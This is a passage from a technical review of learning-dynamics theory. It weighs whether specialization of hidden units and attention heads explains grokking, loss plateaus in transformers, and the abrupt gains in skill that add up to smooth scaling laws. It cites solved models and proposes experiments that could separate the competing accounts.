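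- The cubic teacher has one direction, so there is no work for the units to divide. They end up at $\Phi\approx\pm1$, which makes them more alike than before. Rubin and colleagues call such units specialized, but this is alignment with a feature, not the breaking of a symmetry between units.

Researchers also disagree about whether a barrier separates the two states. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) reports that Zhang, Shang, Yang and Zhang found no entropy barrier and proposed a slow relaxation like that of glass.

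### What the units learn in modular addition

The modular-addition model shows which features the units could specialize to. Suppose a unit's weights on the two numbers $a$ and $b$ are cosines of the same frequency $k$. Squaring their sum produces the product

$$2\cos\frac{2\pi ka}{P}\cos\frac{2\pi kb}{P}=\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b)}{P}+\cos\frac{2\pi k(a-b)}{P},$$

which contains a function of $a+b$. Units with different frequencies and phases can together identify the right answer and cancel the other terms.

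Before the transition, the student does not favor such features. It gives equal weight to all $(P-1)^2$ pairs of nonzero frequencies, although the target uses only the $P-1$ pairs in which both frequencies are the same. It would therefore need about $P^2$ examples, the whole table. After the transition, the weights concentrate on cosines, as in the solution Gromov found in *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023). However, the calculation does not reproduce a jump to perfect accuracy. The error falls by 30% over the range in which both kinds of weight coexist. Rubin and colleagues also had to add an artificial sixth-power weight penalty to make the model solvable.

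Interpretability research gives a similar picture of what the network learns. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2023) works out the algorithm that a one-layer transformer learns for modular addition. This supports an account of grokking as the formation of a circuit, a set of weights that carry out an algorithm. *Provable scaling laws of feature emergence from learning dynamics of grokking* (Tian, 2025) derives scaling laws for how features emerge during grokking.

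A simple Fourier measure can be compared with the overlaps in the solved models. It is the share of a unit's squared weight at its strongest frequency, computed from the Fourier transform of the unit's weights on one of the two input numbers. The share is 100% for a unit with a single frequency. For random weights it averages about 9% when $P=97$, because the measure picks the strongest of 48 frequencies. If this share rises before test accuracy does, the order matches the solved committee machine, where the overlaps separate before the error drops noticeably.

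### A fast fit followed by slow feature learning

Other explanations start with why the network fits its training data so early. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to lazy training, in which the weights move so little that the network behaves like a linear model on its initial features, which are enough to fit the training data but not to generalize. Later the network enters the rich regime, where its features change and the test error falls.

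Their main example is a student committee machine that learns $\tfrac12(\beta_\star\cdot x)^2$ from a fixed set of examples. Each hidden unit computes $h+\tfrac\epsilon2h^2$, and a factor $\alpha$ multiplies the output. A student with fixed features needs a number of examples proportional to the square of the input dimension $D$, but one that learns features needs far fewer. Grokking is possible when the number of examples is between these two amounts. The student first uses the linear part of its units, which cannot help with a quadratic target, and its test error rises. The weights then align with $\beta_\star$ and the test error falls. In the best solution, all weight vectors lie along $\pm\beta_\star$ and average to zero, so their linear parts cancel.

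With a larger $\alpha$, smaller weight changes produce the same change in the output, so the network stays lazy for longer. Kumar and colleagues lengthened the delay by raising $\alpha$ and removed it by lowering $\alpha$. This also worked for a one-layer transformer on modular addition, a network trained on MNIST, and a tanh student learning from a tanh teacher. The result matters for the verdict on specialization because the delay disappears without any change to the task.

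Their networks grokked without weight decay while the weight norm increased, which contradicts the idea that grokking requires shrinking weights. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) had traced grokking to a mismatch in how training and test loss depend on weight norm, and used that idea to induce grokking on images, language and molecules. Kumar and colleagues instead link weight norm to grokking through laziness, since large initial weights make a network lazy. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal role of weight norm as unclear.

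Lyu and colleagues proved a version of this story with weight decay. They start the weights at a large scale $\alpha$, a different quantity from Kumar's output factor, and use a small weight decay $\lambda$. The network must be homogeneous, which means that multiplying all its weights by $c$ multiplies its output by a fixed power of $c$. At first the weights mostly just shrink:

$$\theta(t)\approx\alpha\,e^{-\lambda t}\,\theta_{\text{init}} .$$

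While the factor $\alpha e^{-\lambda t}$ is large, a tiny change in the direction of the weights is enough to fit the training data, so the features stay as they were. This ends when the factor falls to about one, at

$$t\approx\frac{\ln\alpha}{\lambda}.$$

For any constant $c$ between 0 and 1, the classifier still uses its initial features at $(1-c)$ times the predicted transition time and has left that regime by $(1+c)$ times it, so the transition is sharp compared with the delay before it. At the learning rate of 0.002 and weight decay of 0.0001 used in the addition experiment, the formula implies that each tenfold increase in $\alpha$ adds about 11.5 million steps. The proof assumes smooth activations, so it does not strictly cover the ReLU network in that experiment. Without weight decay, the network also generalized eventually, but gradually. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025)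 likewise describes fast convergence to the lazy solution followed by a slow drift towards the rich one.

This argument does not require the later solution to generalize better. Lyu and colleagues built a classification task in which the initial features generalize and the late solution overfits. Test accuracy was perfect at first and then suddenly dropped, which they call misgrokking. A transition to specialized units should not cause this drop, because units that copy the teacher generalize well.

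### Escape from a metastable state

Ersoy and Wiesner propose that weight decay creates barriers in the loss, and that a network stays behind one until minibatch noise carries it over. They study linear networks with three layers of weights and a target with two features. Over a range of weight decay strengths, a network that has learned only one feature is in a stable state, even though learning both would give a lower loss. The expected escape time grows exponentially with the ratio of batch size to learning rate. Escape times at different learning rates fitted this law well.

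However, Ersoy and Wiesner deliberately put the networks behind the barrier by first training them at a weight decay too strong for them to learn the second feature, and then lowering it. These networks took about 5500 epochs to escape, whereas a network with random initial weights learned both features in about ten epochs. With only 25 training samples, a network trapped in this way also showed a gap between training and test error that closed abruptly.

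The experiment shows that trapping can produce behavior that resembles grokking, but it doesn't show that trapping is the usual cause, because ordinary grokking starts from random weights. Grokking doesn't require minibatch noise, since the addition network of Lyu and colleagues grokked under full-batch gradient descent. The barrier requires weight decay, and the division run of Power and colleagues had none.

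### Comparing the delays

Weight decay and initial scale are easy to change, and the accounts disagree about their effects.

| | Stronger weight decay | Larger initial weights |
|---|---|---|
| Measured in grokking | Shorter delay | Longer delay |
| Symmetric plateau, online theory | Longer, and endless above a critical value | Shorter, if differences between units grow too |
| Escape over a barrier | Longer, because the barrier is higher | No delay from random weights |
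| Lazy to rich, no decay | Not needed | Longer |
| Early and late biases | Shorter, in proportion to $1/\lambda$ | Longer, in proportion to $\ln\alpha$ |

Lyu and colleagues measured the effects in their addition network, and Hutchison and Yevick (2025), in *Grokking in the Ising Model*, measured them in a network trained to sort 8-by-8 grids of magnetic spins into four energy ranges. Both sets of results contradict the symmetric plateau on both counts, which rules it out as the cause of the delay in those networks.

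The finite-data theory agrees better with the measurements. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues calculate that too little weight decay can trap a student in the memorizing state, which matches the measured effect. But their calculations describe equilibrium, so they do not predict how the waiting time depends on $\lambda$ or $\alpha$.

The evidence on when the units change is mixed. In the spin network, many neurons went silent and many weights fell close to zero between epochs 10,000 and 17,000, while test accuracy was rising. The effect was stronger in deeper layers, and little changed afterwards. This links the rise in accuracy to a reorganization of the units, but the snapshots are too far apart to show which came first, and units that go silent are not taking on different roles. In Verma's transformers, the attention heads became more alike around the time of generalization and less alike later.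 Neither observation resembles a group of identical units that separate just before the error falls.

Grokking has a threshold in dataset size, as a specialization transition should. Bi and colleagues put it near 40% of the addition table in their finite-size study. For some other operations, Power and colleagues saw no generalization within their step budget even with 95% of the entries. However, a threshold is weak evidence for specialization, because models without specializing units also have thresholds.

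### Grokking without units that can specialize

In *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) found grokking in linear networks trained on a linear teacher with Gaussian inputs. This is the usual setting of specialization theory, but without nonlinear hidden units. The output of a linear network depends only on the product of its weight matrices, so rotating the hidden units into one another doesn't change it, and no unit needs a role of its own. They derived the full training dynamics and how the grokking time depends on dimensions, sample size, regularization and initialization. They concluded that the sharp rise in accuracy can be an artifact of how one measures it.

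Test accuracy can rise well after training accuracy even when the student changes smoothly. Suppose a linear student has learned everything except its weight along one direction. New inputs have variance 1 in that direction, but the training inputs happen to have variance 0.01. Under gradient flow, the weight error shrinks as $e^{-0.01t}$, and the typical error on the training examples is a tenth of the error on new ones. If the weight error starts at 1 and an output counts as correct when it lies within 0.001 of the label, training accuracy is 95% and test accuracy is 16% at $t=528$. Test accuracy reaches 95% at $t=758$. The test loss falls by the same 2% per unit of time throughout.

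In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) observed grokking in linear regression and Gaussian processes, which have no trained hidden units. They also induced it on algorithmic datasets by adding input dimensions that contain spurious information.

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, solve a model that makes the role of such dimensions explicit. Each input has one weak feature that determines the label, with amplitude $\varepsilon$, and $d$ nuisance features that are pure noise. The model's output is

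$$f(x)=uv\,x^{(1)}+w\cdot z,$$

where $x^{(1)}$ is the useful feature and $z$ the nuisance. With 400 examples and 360 nuisance features, the nuisance weights alone can classify about 99.9% of the training examples. Test accuracy is then at chance and reaches 95% only when $\varepsilon uv$, the contribution of the useful feature, has grown to about 0.83. Its growth is logistic, with a rate proportional to $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ and a starting value of 0.01, the equations give a time of about 3100, roughly eight times as long as the slowest nuisance direction takes to settle.

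This model groks without weight decay. A weight decay of 0.0001 lengthens the delay to about 3900, and one of 0.001 stops the model from learning the useful feature. The model also has a sample-size threshold, because when nuisance features outnumber examples, they can fit every label, leaving nothing to drive learning of the useful feature. A model with no units to specialize can thus show a long plateau, a sudden rise and a minimum data requirement.

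These examples show that grokking can happen without specialization, but they do not rule out specialization in networks that learn modular addition.

### The claim of a dimensional phase transition

*Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* claims to have found a transition in the gradients. The method redistributes unusually large gradients over a random graph that connects the network's parameters. A large gradient can push its neighbours over a threshold, and the resulting cascade is called an avalanche. The largest avalanche grows with the number of parameters $N$ as $N^D$, where $D$ is the effective dimension. $D$ rose from 0.90 before the jump in accuracy to 1.20 after it.

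The paper's XOR experiment does not test grokking, despite the title. XOR has only four possible inputs, and the network is trained and evaluated on all four. In the example run, training and evaluation accuracy jump together at epoch 27, so there is no delay between fitting and generalizing. The paper calls the missing test set a "methodological feature, not a limitation" because it isolates the change in the gradients, but without a test set the experiment cannot show delayed generalization. With four inputs, accuracy can only take five values, so it must rise in jumps. XOR also has no linear signal, which is enough to explain a slow start.

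There are further reasons for caution:

- The threshold is the 90th percentile of the gradients, so a tenth of the parameters exceed it in a network of any size. An exponent near 1 is therefore close to what the method produces by construction, and random gradients do give 0.99.
- The networks have between 81 and 2001 parameters. Across that range, the difference between exponents of 0.90 and 1.20 amounts to a factor of 2.6 in avalanche size.
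- $D$ changes gradually during training. An exponent that passes through 1 is not a singularity, so this is not evidence for a phase transition in the strict sense.
- The redistributed gradients also update the weights, turning the gradient by about 30 degrees. A companion study reportedly finds the same crossing without this interference.

That companion study also covers a transformer that learns addition modulo 59 with a separate test set, so the evidence about grokking depends on it. Neither the avalanches nor $D$ measures whether hidden units take on different roles, so even a confirmed transition would not show whether they specialize.

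### How much of grokking specialization explains

Specialization theory plausibly explains what a network has learned once it generalizes on modular addition. Its units have changed from responding to arbitrary combinations of the inputs to responding to the few frequencies the task needs, and this change becomes favourable only above a minimum amount of data. The strongest support comes from the calculations of Rubin and colleagues, although they describe alignment with features more than a division of labour between units.

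Specialization theory does not explain the delay in grokking. The symmetric plateau predicts the wrong response to weight decay and initial scale, and the finite-data theory does not model training time. The lazy-to-rich account and the proof by Lyu and colleagues explain why networks fit the training data before they generalize and how long the delay lasts, without requiring symmetry between units. The two explanations are compatible, because the slow change of features that ends the lazy period may be a specialization of units.

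An experimenter can separate the two explanations for the delay, lazy training and a barrier between the memorizing and specialized states, by lowering the output scale $\alpha$ until training and test accuracy rise together, while recording a unit-level measure such as the Fourier share. If the units still end up with distinct frequencies, they specialize whether or not the network groks, and lazy training caused the delay. If the delay persists in a network that learns features from the start, the barrier becomes a much better explanation.

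## Judging sudden loss drops in transformers

Specialization theory can explain a sudden loss drop in a transformer only if the network contains interchangeable parts that take on different roles. Attention heads are the obvious candidates. Each head scores the tokens in its context and takes a weighted average of them, and the layer sums the results from its heads. Heads in the same layer therefore have the same permutation symmetry as the hidden units of a soft committee machine. Heads in different layers are not interchangeable, because a later layer takes the output of an earlier one as its input.

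The theory predicts that the attention heads in a layer do the same job while the loss is on a plateau and begin to differ just before it falls. This happens in some small tasks, but similar loss curves also appear in transformers with only one head.

### Syntax heads and dataset size

BERT is a language model that learns to fill in masked words. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (*Sudden Drops in the Loss*, 2024) studied how some of its attention heads come to follow grammatical relations during training, alongside a sharp drop in the loss. Catteau and colleagues asked whether such heads also appear suddenly as the dataset grows. They trained BERT-Small, which has four layers of eight heads, from random weights on 1000 to 60,000 sequences of text, with five seeds for each size. The sequences and masks stayed fixed during a run, so longer training did not add new data. They evaluated every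 run at the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss.

To measure grammatical knowledge, they used 1000 annotated newspaper sentences. For each word, they checked whether the other word a head attends to most is its grammatical parent (for an article, the noun it belongs to). The unlabeled attachment score is the share of parents that the best single head finds. It rose sharply over a limited range of dataset sizes, and the validation loss changed abruptly in the same range. Results also varied more across seeds near the rise, as they should near a continuous phase transition.

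Catteau and colleagues regard this as strong support for a statistical phase transition in head specialization. The experiment leaves room for other readings:

- The score uses only the best head. It rises whether one head learns grammar or all eight heads of a layer do, so it cannot show that the heads divided the work.
- Networks trained on small datasets overfit early, and the loss drop during training appeared only when the dataset was large enough. The threshold may therefore mark the dataset size at which a network reaches the drop before it overfits. Catteau and colleagues found the rise at learning rates that differed by a factor of eight, but they note that early stopping makes the critical number of sequences depend on the learning rate. A threshold in the equilibrium theory would not.
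- The four most frequent grammatical relations appeared at the same dataset size. A theory in which heads pick up features one after another would predict separate thresholds, unless the features are about equally strong.

### A retrieval task for several heads

Catteau and colleagues also solved a model in which they could compute the heads' overlaps with known features. Each input is a sequence of $L$ tokens, each a vector of $D$ random numbers. One token, at a random position, also carries a signal, and the network must output that token. Each head has a single weight vector $k_h$. It scores each token by its inner product with $k_h$, converts the scores into attention weights with a softmax, and outputs the weighted average of the tokens. The layer averages the outputs of its $H$ heads.

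Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles, so the error depends only on where the attention goes:

$$\mathcal E=\frac12\Big\langle\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big(\delta_{\ell}-\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}a_{h\ell}\Big)^2\Big\rangle .$$

Here $a_{h\ell}$ is the attention of head $h$ to token $\ell$, and $\delta_\ell$ is 1 for the informative token and 0 for the others. With ten tokens and uniform attention, the error is 0.45.

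In the simplest version, the signal is the sum of two fixed directions, one with a constant sign and one whose sign flips at random from sequence to sequence. Both heads can use the constant direction in the same way. But a head that points along the flipping direction attends to the informative token when the sign is positive and avoids it when the sign is negative, so covering both cases takes two heads with opposite overlaps. If the flipping signal were the only one and very strong, two such heads would reach an error of 0.14, compared with 0.28 for two heads whose overlaps have the same sign.

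The trained network can be in one of three states, depending on the sample ratio $\alpha=N/D$ (the number of sequences per input dimension) and the strength $\lambda$ of a penalty on large weights.

| State | Overlap with the constant direction | Overlap with the flipping direction | Distance between the heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical heads | Equal | Zero | Zero |
| Different heads, no new feature | Equal | Zero | Positive |
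| Specialized heads | Equal | Opposite signs | Positive |

With a strong enough penalty, the network goes directly from identical to specialized heads as the amount of data grows. With a weak penalty, it first passes through the middle state, which delays specialization because the heads use their differences to fit chance patterns in the training set. Catteau and colleagues compare this middle state to the memorizing state that Pérez Ortiz and colleagues found in committee machines.

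The transition to specialized heads is continuous. The overlaps grow from zero, and the error as a function of the amount of data has a kink instead of a jump, as in the two-unit committee machine with erf units. The model therefore does not predict a sudden drop in the error at the critical dataset size.

A second version has several features whose coefficients vary at random around zero, with a different variance for each feature. No direction is easy to learn. Below the first transition the network learns nothing useful, and its test error rises at first because it fits noise. Above it, the heads recover the features in order of strength, with a separate transition for each. Catteau and colleagues worked this out for four heads and two features with variances 5 and 4. With $D=4000$, the best possible learner could begin to detect the two features at 160 and 250 sequences, and the attention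 layer needs more sequences than that.

Catteau and colleagues checked these calculations by training attention layers with $D$ from 2000 to 6000 from random weights, mostly with ten seeds per setting. The errors and overlaps agreed with the theory. The theory assumes replica symmetry, roughly that different low-loss solutions for the same data all resemble one another to the same degree. Nobody has proved this for a loss like theirs, and they say the assumption needs particular scrutiny when the penalty is weak, which is when the middle state appears. The simulations ran until the loss converged, so they support the predicted end states but don't show how long a plateau lasts.

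### From the amount of data to the time of the drop

To interpret a loss curve, a reader needs a prediction about training time. Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of Softmax Attention Heads*, had studied the same retrieval task with fresh data at every step. According to Catteau and colleagues, they found that the overlaps obey a closed set of equations and that specialization begins with an exponential escape from a saddle. Catteau and colleagues then connected the time of this escape to the critical sample ratio.

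The argument uses the version with random coefficients, where the point with all head weights equal to zero is a saddle. Let $C$ be the steepest downward curvature of the average loss at that point, along the strongest feature. With fresh data and very small steps, the overlap with that feature grows as $e^{C\tau}$, where $\tau$ is training time. Random initial weights of size $\eta$ give a starting overlap of about $\eta/\sqrt D$, so the escape takes about

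$$\tau\approx\frac{\ln(\sqrt D/\eta)}{C}.$$

With a fixed dataset, the data push the weights away from zero with strength $\alpha C$, and the penalty pulls them back with strength $\lambda$. The zero state becomes unstable when the push exceeds the pull, which happens above $\alpha=\lambda/C$. The same curvature therefore determines both the time of the drop and the critical amount of data.

For one feature of variance $\nu$ and an even number of heads, expanding the loss around zero gives

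$$C=\frac{\nu\,(L-1)(L-2)}{L^3H}.$$

Catteau and colleagues simulated the case $\nu=8$, $L=5$, $H=2$, $\lambda=3$, $D=5000$ and $\eta=0.001$. The formula gives $C=0.384$, an escape time of about 29 and a critical ratio of 7.8, or 39,000 sequences. Both simulated transitions occurred near the predicted values.

The correspondence holds only when the penalty and the sample ratio are both large, the initial weights are vanishingly small, and the first transition involves only one feature. In this limit the critical amount of data is also proportional to $\lambda$. In the simulated case, the best possible learner could detect the feature from about 80 sequences, while the attention layer needs about 500 times as many. Its threshold of 39,000 therefore measures how much data it takes to outweigh the penalty, and is a poor guide to how much the task requires. This weakens the suggestion that a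 drop during training reveals an underlying statistical threshold, although the two share a cause in this model.

The expansion also shows that the value $C=0.384$ belongs to two heads that move in opposite directions, while two heads that move together escape at a rate of only 0.176. The heads therefore separate as they leave the saddle, without first sharing a learned role. The plateau comes from weights near zero, as in the small-initialization account, and ends when the heads separate. The loss stays at its starting value until then, which looks more like a typical transformer plateau than the small second drop of the textbook committee machine.

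### Heads that share a pattern before they separate

*Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) describes a training stage much closer to the classic symmetric plateau. In its task, the next token depends to different degrees on three groups of four earlier positions. A transformer block with three heads can solve the task by giving each head one group. Early in training, all three heads attended to the most important group. One head then moved to the second group while the other two stayed, and eventually each head had its own group. The network's predictions followed the same sequence, first approaching those of a model that could use only the nearest group, then those of a model that could use two.

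The most direct evidence for the role of symmetry is a control run in a simplified version of the network. When Yüksel and colleagues started all heads with the same weights, the heads stayed identical and the network learned only the first pattern. Small random differences between the heads restored the later stages, which took longer to appear when the initial weights were smaller.

To analyse the stages, Yüksel and colleagues replaced the task with a regression problem whose loss depends only on how well the heads' combined output matches the target. In this problem, identical heads converge to the strongest pattern, and each supplies an equal share of the output. A single optimal head reaches the same loss, so the plateau has the height that specialization theory predicts from a narrower network. If the three patterns have strengths in the ratio 2.25 : 1.5 : 1, the plateaus lie at 39%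 and 12% of the initial error. The drops in error are much larger than the one in the two-unit committee machine.

On the plateau, the heads all learn only the dominant pattern, whereas the units of the committee machine overlap equally with all teacher units. Even when the three patterns were equally strong, the network learned one first and then the other two together. A symmetric plateau in attention heads should therefore appear as several heads with the same sharp attention pattern, rather than an even mixture of the patterns the heads will later have.

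Yüksel and colleagues proved that heads whose initial weights differ by at most $\epsilon$ stay close together for at least a time that grows with $\ln(1/\epsilon)$, which agrees with the logarithmic plateau length of the solved committee machine. The result does not predict when the heads separate. The proofs concern the regression problem with the exact average loss. They also treat each stage separately, starting from suitable weights, so they do not follow a transformer through a whole run.

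The number of stages also depends on the amount of data. With 600 training sequences, the network put almost no attention on the third group. Catteau and colleagues repeated the experiment with fixed datasets, a small weight penalty and training to convergence, and found that networks trained on more data used more groups. In this task, the heads specialize further both as training proceeds and as the dataset grows.

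### Plateaus in transformers with one head

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a transformer with one layer and one head to compute a moving sum. The network received 16 numbers and had to copy the first, then add each adjacent pair modulo 17. Every training step used fresh data, as in the online theory. The loss stalled and then fell abruptly.

During the plateau, the network predicted the copied number correctly and little else. About 80% of its outputs equaled the next output, compared with about 6% in the correct answers. The hidden states at different output positions were nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, which means that the network represented different positions alike. This does not establish a symmetric plateau, in which specialization theory predicts that different units or heads are alike. Testing that prediction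 requires a separate measurement.

The share of attention on the positions that the task requires rose gradually while the loss was still flat. Gopalani and Hu then intervened on the attention itself:

- Multiplying the attention on the correct positions by ten from the start shortened training and lowered the peak similarity of the hidden states to about 0.6.
- Multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 prolonged the plateau.
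- Starting with the final attention weights and embeddings, and training the rest from random weights, removed the plateau.
- Starting with the final feed-forward weights did not remove it.

The last two results matter because a one-head transformer still has one permutation symmetry, among the neurons of its feed-forward layer. The plateau disappeared when those neurons started from random weights with the correct attention already in place, which should not have happened if they had caused it. The cause was the slow learning of a single attention pattern, and Gopalani and Hu leave open why that learning is slow. They report similar behavior in variants with several heads.

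Gopalani and Hu also examined early checkpoints of language models. In Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the similarity between tokens' hidden states rose from 0.4–0.65 at initialization to above 0.9 within a few steps. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, it fell from 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. Because they compared tokens rather than attention heads, the results do not show whether the heads were alike.

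In *Focus and Dilution*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a different sequence of stages in one single-head attention block. They trained it from small initial weights on sequences where each token depends only on the one before it. The embeddings and output weights first lined up along one direction, while the attention weights barely changed. Attention then concentrated on the most frequent token and later spread out again. Finally, the embeddings grew in a new direction, which let the network tell the rarer tokens apart, and the cycle started over. Similar patterns appeared in training on Wikipedia text and simple children's stories.

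Symmetry among tokens also matters here. If all the rare tokens are equally frequent, the network reaches a point where the gradient is zero and the linearized equations have no unstable direction. A small difference $\delta$ in their frequencies creates an unstable direction with a growth rate proportional to $\delta$, so halving the difference should roughly double the wait. On a symmetric plateau, halving the difference between two units adds only a fixed amount of time. An experimenter could therefore tell the two apart by changing the token frequencies in synthetic data.

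Even a sharp threshold in dataset size can occur with a single head. According to Catteau and colleagues, *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) established such a transition for the emergence of a single copy head. With only one head, the transition cannot be a division of labor between heads.

### Induction heads and small language models

An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, which lets the model continue a repeated sequence. *In-Context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) linked these heads to a model's ability to learn from examples in its input. Researchers often cite them as an example of a mechanism that appears suddenly during training.

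In the usual mechanism, a head in an earlier layer records which token came before each position, and the induction head in a later layer uses this record to find the match. No permutation symmetry connects the two heads, because they are in different layers. Each is of little use without the other, so the gradient towards either is weak until both have begun to form. This is more like learning a product of several inputs than escaping a symmetric plateau. Symmetry could still delay the process within a layer if several heads first shared one of the two roles. To show this, an experimenter would have to compare all the heads in the layer, not just record when an induction head appears.

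Some claimed transitions involve no sudden loss drop. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a character-level model with 3.6 million parameters on a small collection of Shakespeare's text. They report a transition when the output changes from fragments to words, based on word length, the number of correct words and the statistics of word counts. They say the transition is not apparent in the training or validation loss. Word counts do not show whether any heads or neurons changed roles, and results from a single model size cannot distinguish a phase transition from a smooth change.

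### Tying the heads together

Specialization theory explains the stages in the task of Yüksel and colleagues. The heads share a pattern, identical heads remain stuck, and the drop begins when one head starts to differ from the others. The theory also explains how the plateau ends in the retrieval model, although the plateau itself comes from weights near zero. It does not explain the drops in one-head transformers. The published evidence is not enough to tell whether it explains the drops associated with BERT's syntax heads and with induction heads.

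An experiment with tied heads could. Start all the heads of each layer with the same weights, switch off dropout (which would randomly make them different), and train as usual. The heads then stay identical, and each layer has the function of a layer with one head. The comparison with an ordinary run has several possible outcomes:

- **The tied network levels off at the height of the ordinary plateau.** The drop then requires the heads to differ, as specialization theory predicts.
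- **The tied network drops at about the same time and by about the same amount.** Head specialization is then not the cause.
- **The tied network drops later and by less.** This fits the retrieval model, where two identical heads take about 63 units of time to leave the saddle and two free heads take 29.

The plateau's height is the quantity to compare, because the tied network has less capacity and could end with a worse loss even if the theory were wrong. If the first outcome occurs, the experimenter can check the mechanism by enlarging the differences between the heads at a checkpoint on the ordinary plateau, which should make the drop happen earlier.

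For BERT, the experimenter should also record every head's score on every grammatical relation at each checkpoint, not just the best score. If the heads in a layer score nearly the same before the drop and differently after it, they have specialized. If one head improves while the rest stay at chance, the network has learned a new attention pattern, and the heads had no shared role before the drop. In that case, a theory of how a single head learns would be more likely to explain the length of the plateau.

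## Judging sudden gains in skill as models and training runs grow

A skill can appear abruptly partway through a training run, as the training set grows, or as models get larger, and people call all three emergence. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) uses the word for abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. Classical specialization theory covers training time and the amount of data, but it does not directly describe growth in model size, because it fixes the number of hidden units. Language models usually gain parameters, data and training steps together, so it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

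### A smooth loss made of abrupt steps

The average loss of a large language model mostly declines smoothly, but abrupt steps can add up to a smooth curve, as they do for the best possible learner in wide networks with power-law readouts. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, derived the same effect for SGD. Their target is a sum of $P$ tasks of decreasing strength,

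$$f^*(x)=\sum_{p=1}^{P}a_p\,\sigma(v_p\cdot x),\qquad a_p\propto p^{-\beta}.$$

The directions $v_p$ are orthogonal, and $\sigma$ is an even function with information exponent above 2, so each task on its own would cause a long search phase. The student has $K$ hidden units and learns by one-pass SGD from very small weights:

$$f(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|w_k\|^2\,\sigma\Big(\frac{w_k\cdot x}{\|w_k\|}\Big).$$

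The direction of $w_k$ determines what the unit responds to, and its length determines how much the unit contributes.

Take a single task of strength $a$ with $\sigma=h_4$, the fourth Hermite polynomial. While the overlap $m$ between unit and task is small, its square grows as $8am^4$, which gives

$$m^2(t)=\frac1{1/m_0^2-8at},$$

where $t$ is the number of steps times the learning rate. In 1000 dimensions, a random start has $m_0^2\approx0.001$. Halfway through the wait, $m^2$ is only 0.002, and after 90% of it 0.01, so nearly all of the alignment happens in the last tenth. The unit stays short until it has found the direction and then grows quickly. The loss is therefore flat until about $t=1/(8am_0^2)$ and then drops by an amount proportional to $a^2$.

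To learn many tasks, the student's units must not all align with the strongest one. Once a unit aligns with $v_p$, it grows until its output cancels the term $a_p\,\sigma(v_p\cdot x)$ in the error. The gradient depends only on the remaining error, so the task stops attracting other units. Ren and colleagues call this automatic deflation, and it requires the squared loss. Under the correlation loss, strong tasks continue to attract units, and an earlier analysis based on that loss needed a number of units exponential in $1/a_P$, where $a_P$ is the strength of the weakest task.

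The student units specialize, one to each task, but they never go through a symmetric plateau. This is because, with orthogonal directions, terms of order four and above pull a unit towards a single direction rather than towards a sum that several units could share. The delay before each drop is the time a unit spends searching for its direction. For $h_4$, which unit learns which task depends on the product of the task's strength and the unit's initial squared overlap. Unused units stay near zero.

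The student learns task $p$ abruptly, at a time proportional to $p^\beta$. For $\beta=1$, this time is proportional to $p$, and the tasks not yet learned contribute $\sum_{q>p}1/q^2\approx1/p$ to the loss, so the loss falls as $1/t$.

| Tasks learned | Time, relative to the first task | Remaining loss | Share of the loss removed by the latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.645 | 61% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.095 | 9.5% |
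| 100 | 100 | 0.010 | 1% |

These values assume that all tasks start with the same overlap. For other exponents above 1/2, the loss falls as $t^{-(2\beta-1)/\beta}$. Ren and colleagues simulated 1024 tasks in 2048 dimensions with $\beta=0.8$, using gradient descent on the exact average loss. The early steps merged into a power law, and the loss then levelled off at a value that depended on the student's width.

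### Time, data and size in the same model

This model shows all three kinds of emergence, with different exponents. Within a run at a fixed learning rate, the number of steps before task $p$ appears is proportional to $p^\beta$. Across runs with different amounts of data, the number of examples needed to learn task $p$ is proportional to $p^{2\beta}$, because a weaker task has a weaker signal and needs a smaller learning rate to keep the noise below that signal. A student with $K$ units learns about $K$ tasks, up to a logarithmic factor, however long it trains.

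For $\beta=1$, the tenth task appears after ten times as many steps as the first in a given run. A run just long enough to learn ten tasks needs a hundred times as many examples as one that learns only the strongest task. A student with five units never learns the tenth task. The loss falls as $1/t$ within a run but only as $n^{-1/2}$ across runs with $n$ examples each. The same $n^{-1/2}$ follows from Nguyen and Barbier's count of the units that the best possible learner can recover. A plot that combines checkpoints of one run with the final results of others would mix the two scaling laws.

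The proof makes several assumptions that language models violate:

- The inputs are Gaussian, with equal variance in every direction. Ren and colleagues leave unequal variances to future work.
- The tasks are orthogonal, and the student's units have the same activation function as the target. Real skills probably share features.
- The information exponent is above 2, which keeps the tasks from interfering. A second-order term would let the student learn the whole subspace before any individual direction, as in Ren and Lee's targets.
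- There are very few tasks for the number of inputs. Ignoring constants, the theorem's conditions for learning ten tasks require more than $10^{24}$ input dimensions.

The simulations had half as many tasks as dimensions, which suggests that the last condition is far stricter than necessary. Later work obtains similar results for other targets. In *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery*, Wortsman Zurich, Tabanelli and colleagues (2026) proved that the features of a hierarchical target are recovered at sharp thresholds in the amount of data, and showed that these transitions add up to a power law. They used a layer-by-layer spectral algorithm, not SGD. *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models* (2026) also studies targets whose directions decline in importance according to a power law.

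### Skills that are discrete by assumption

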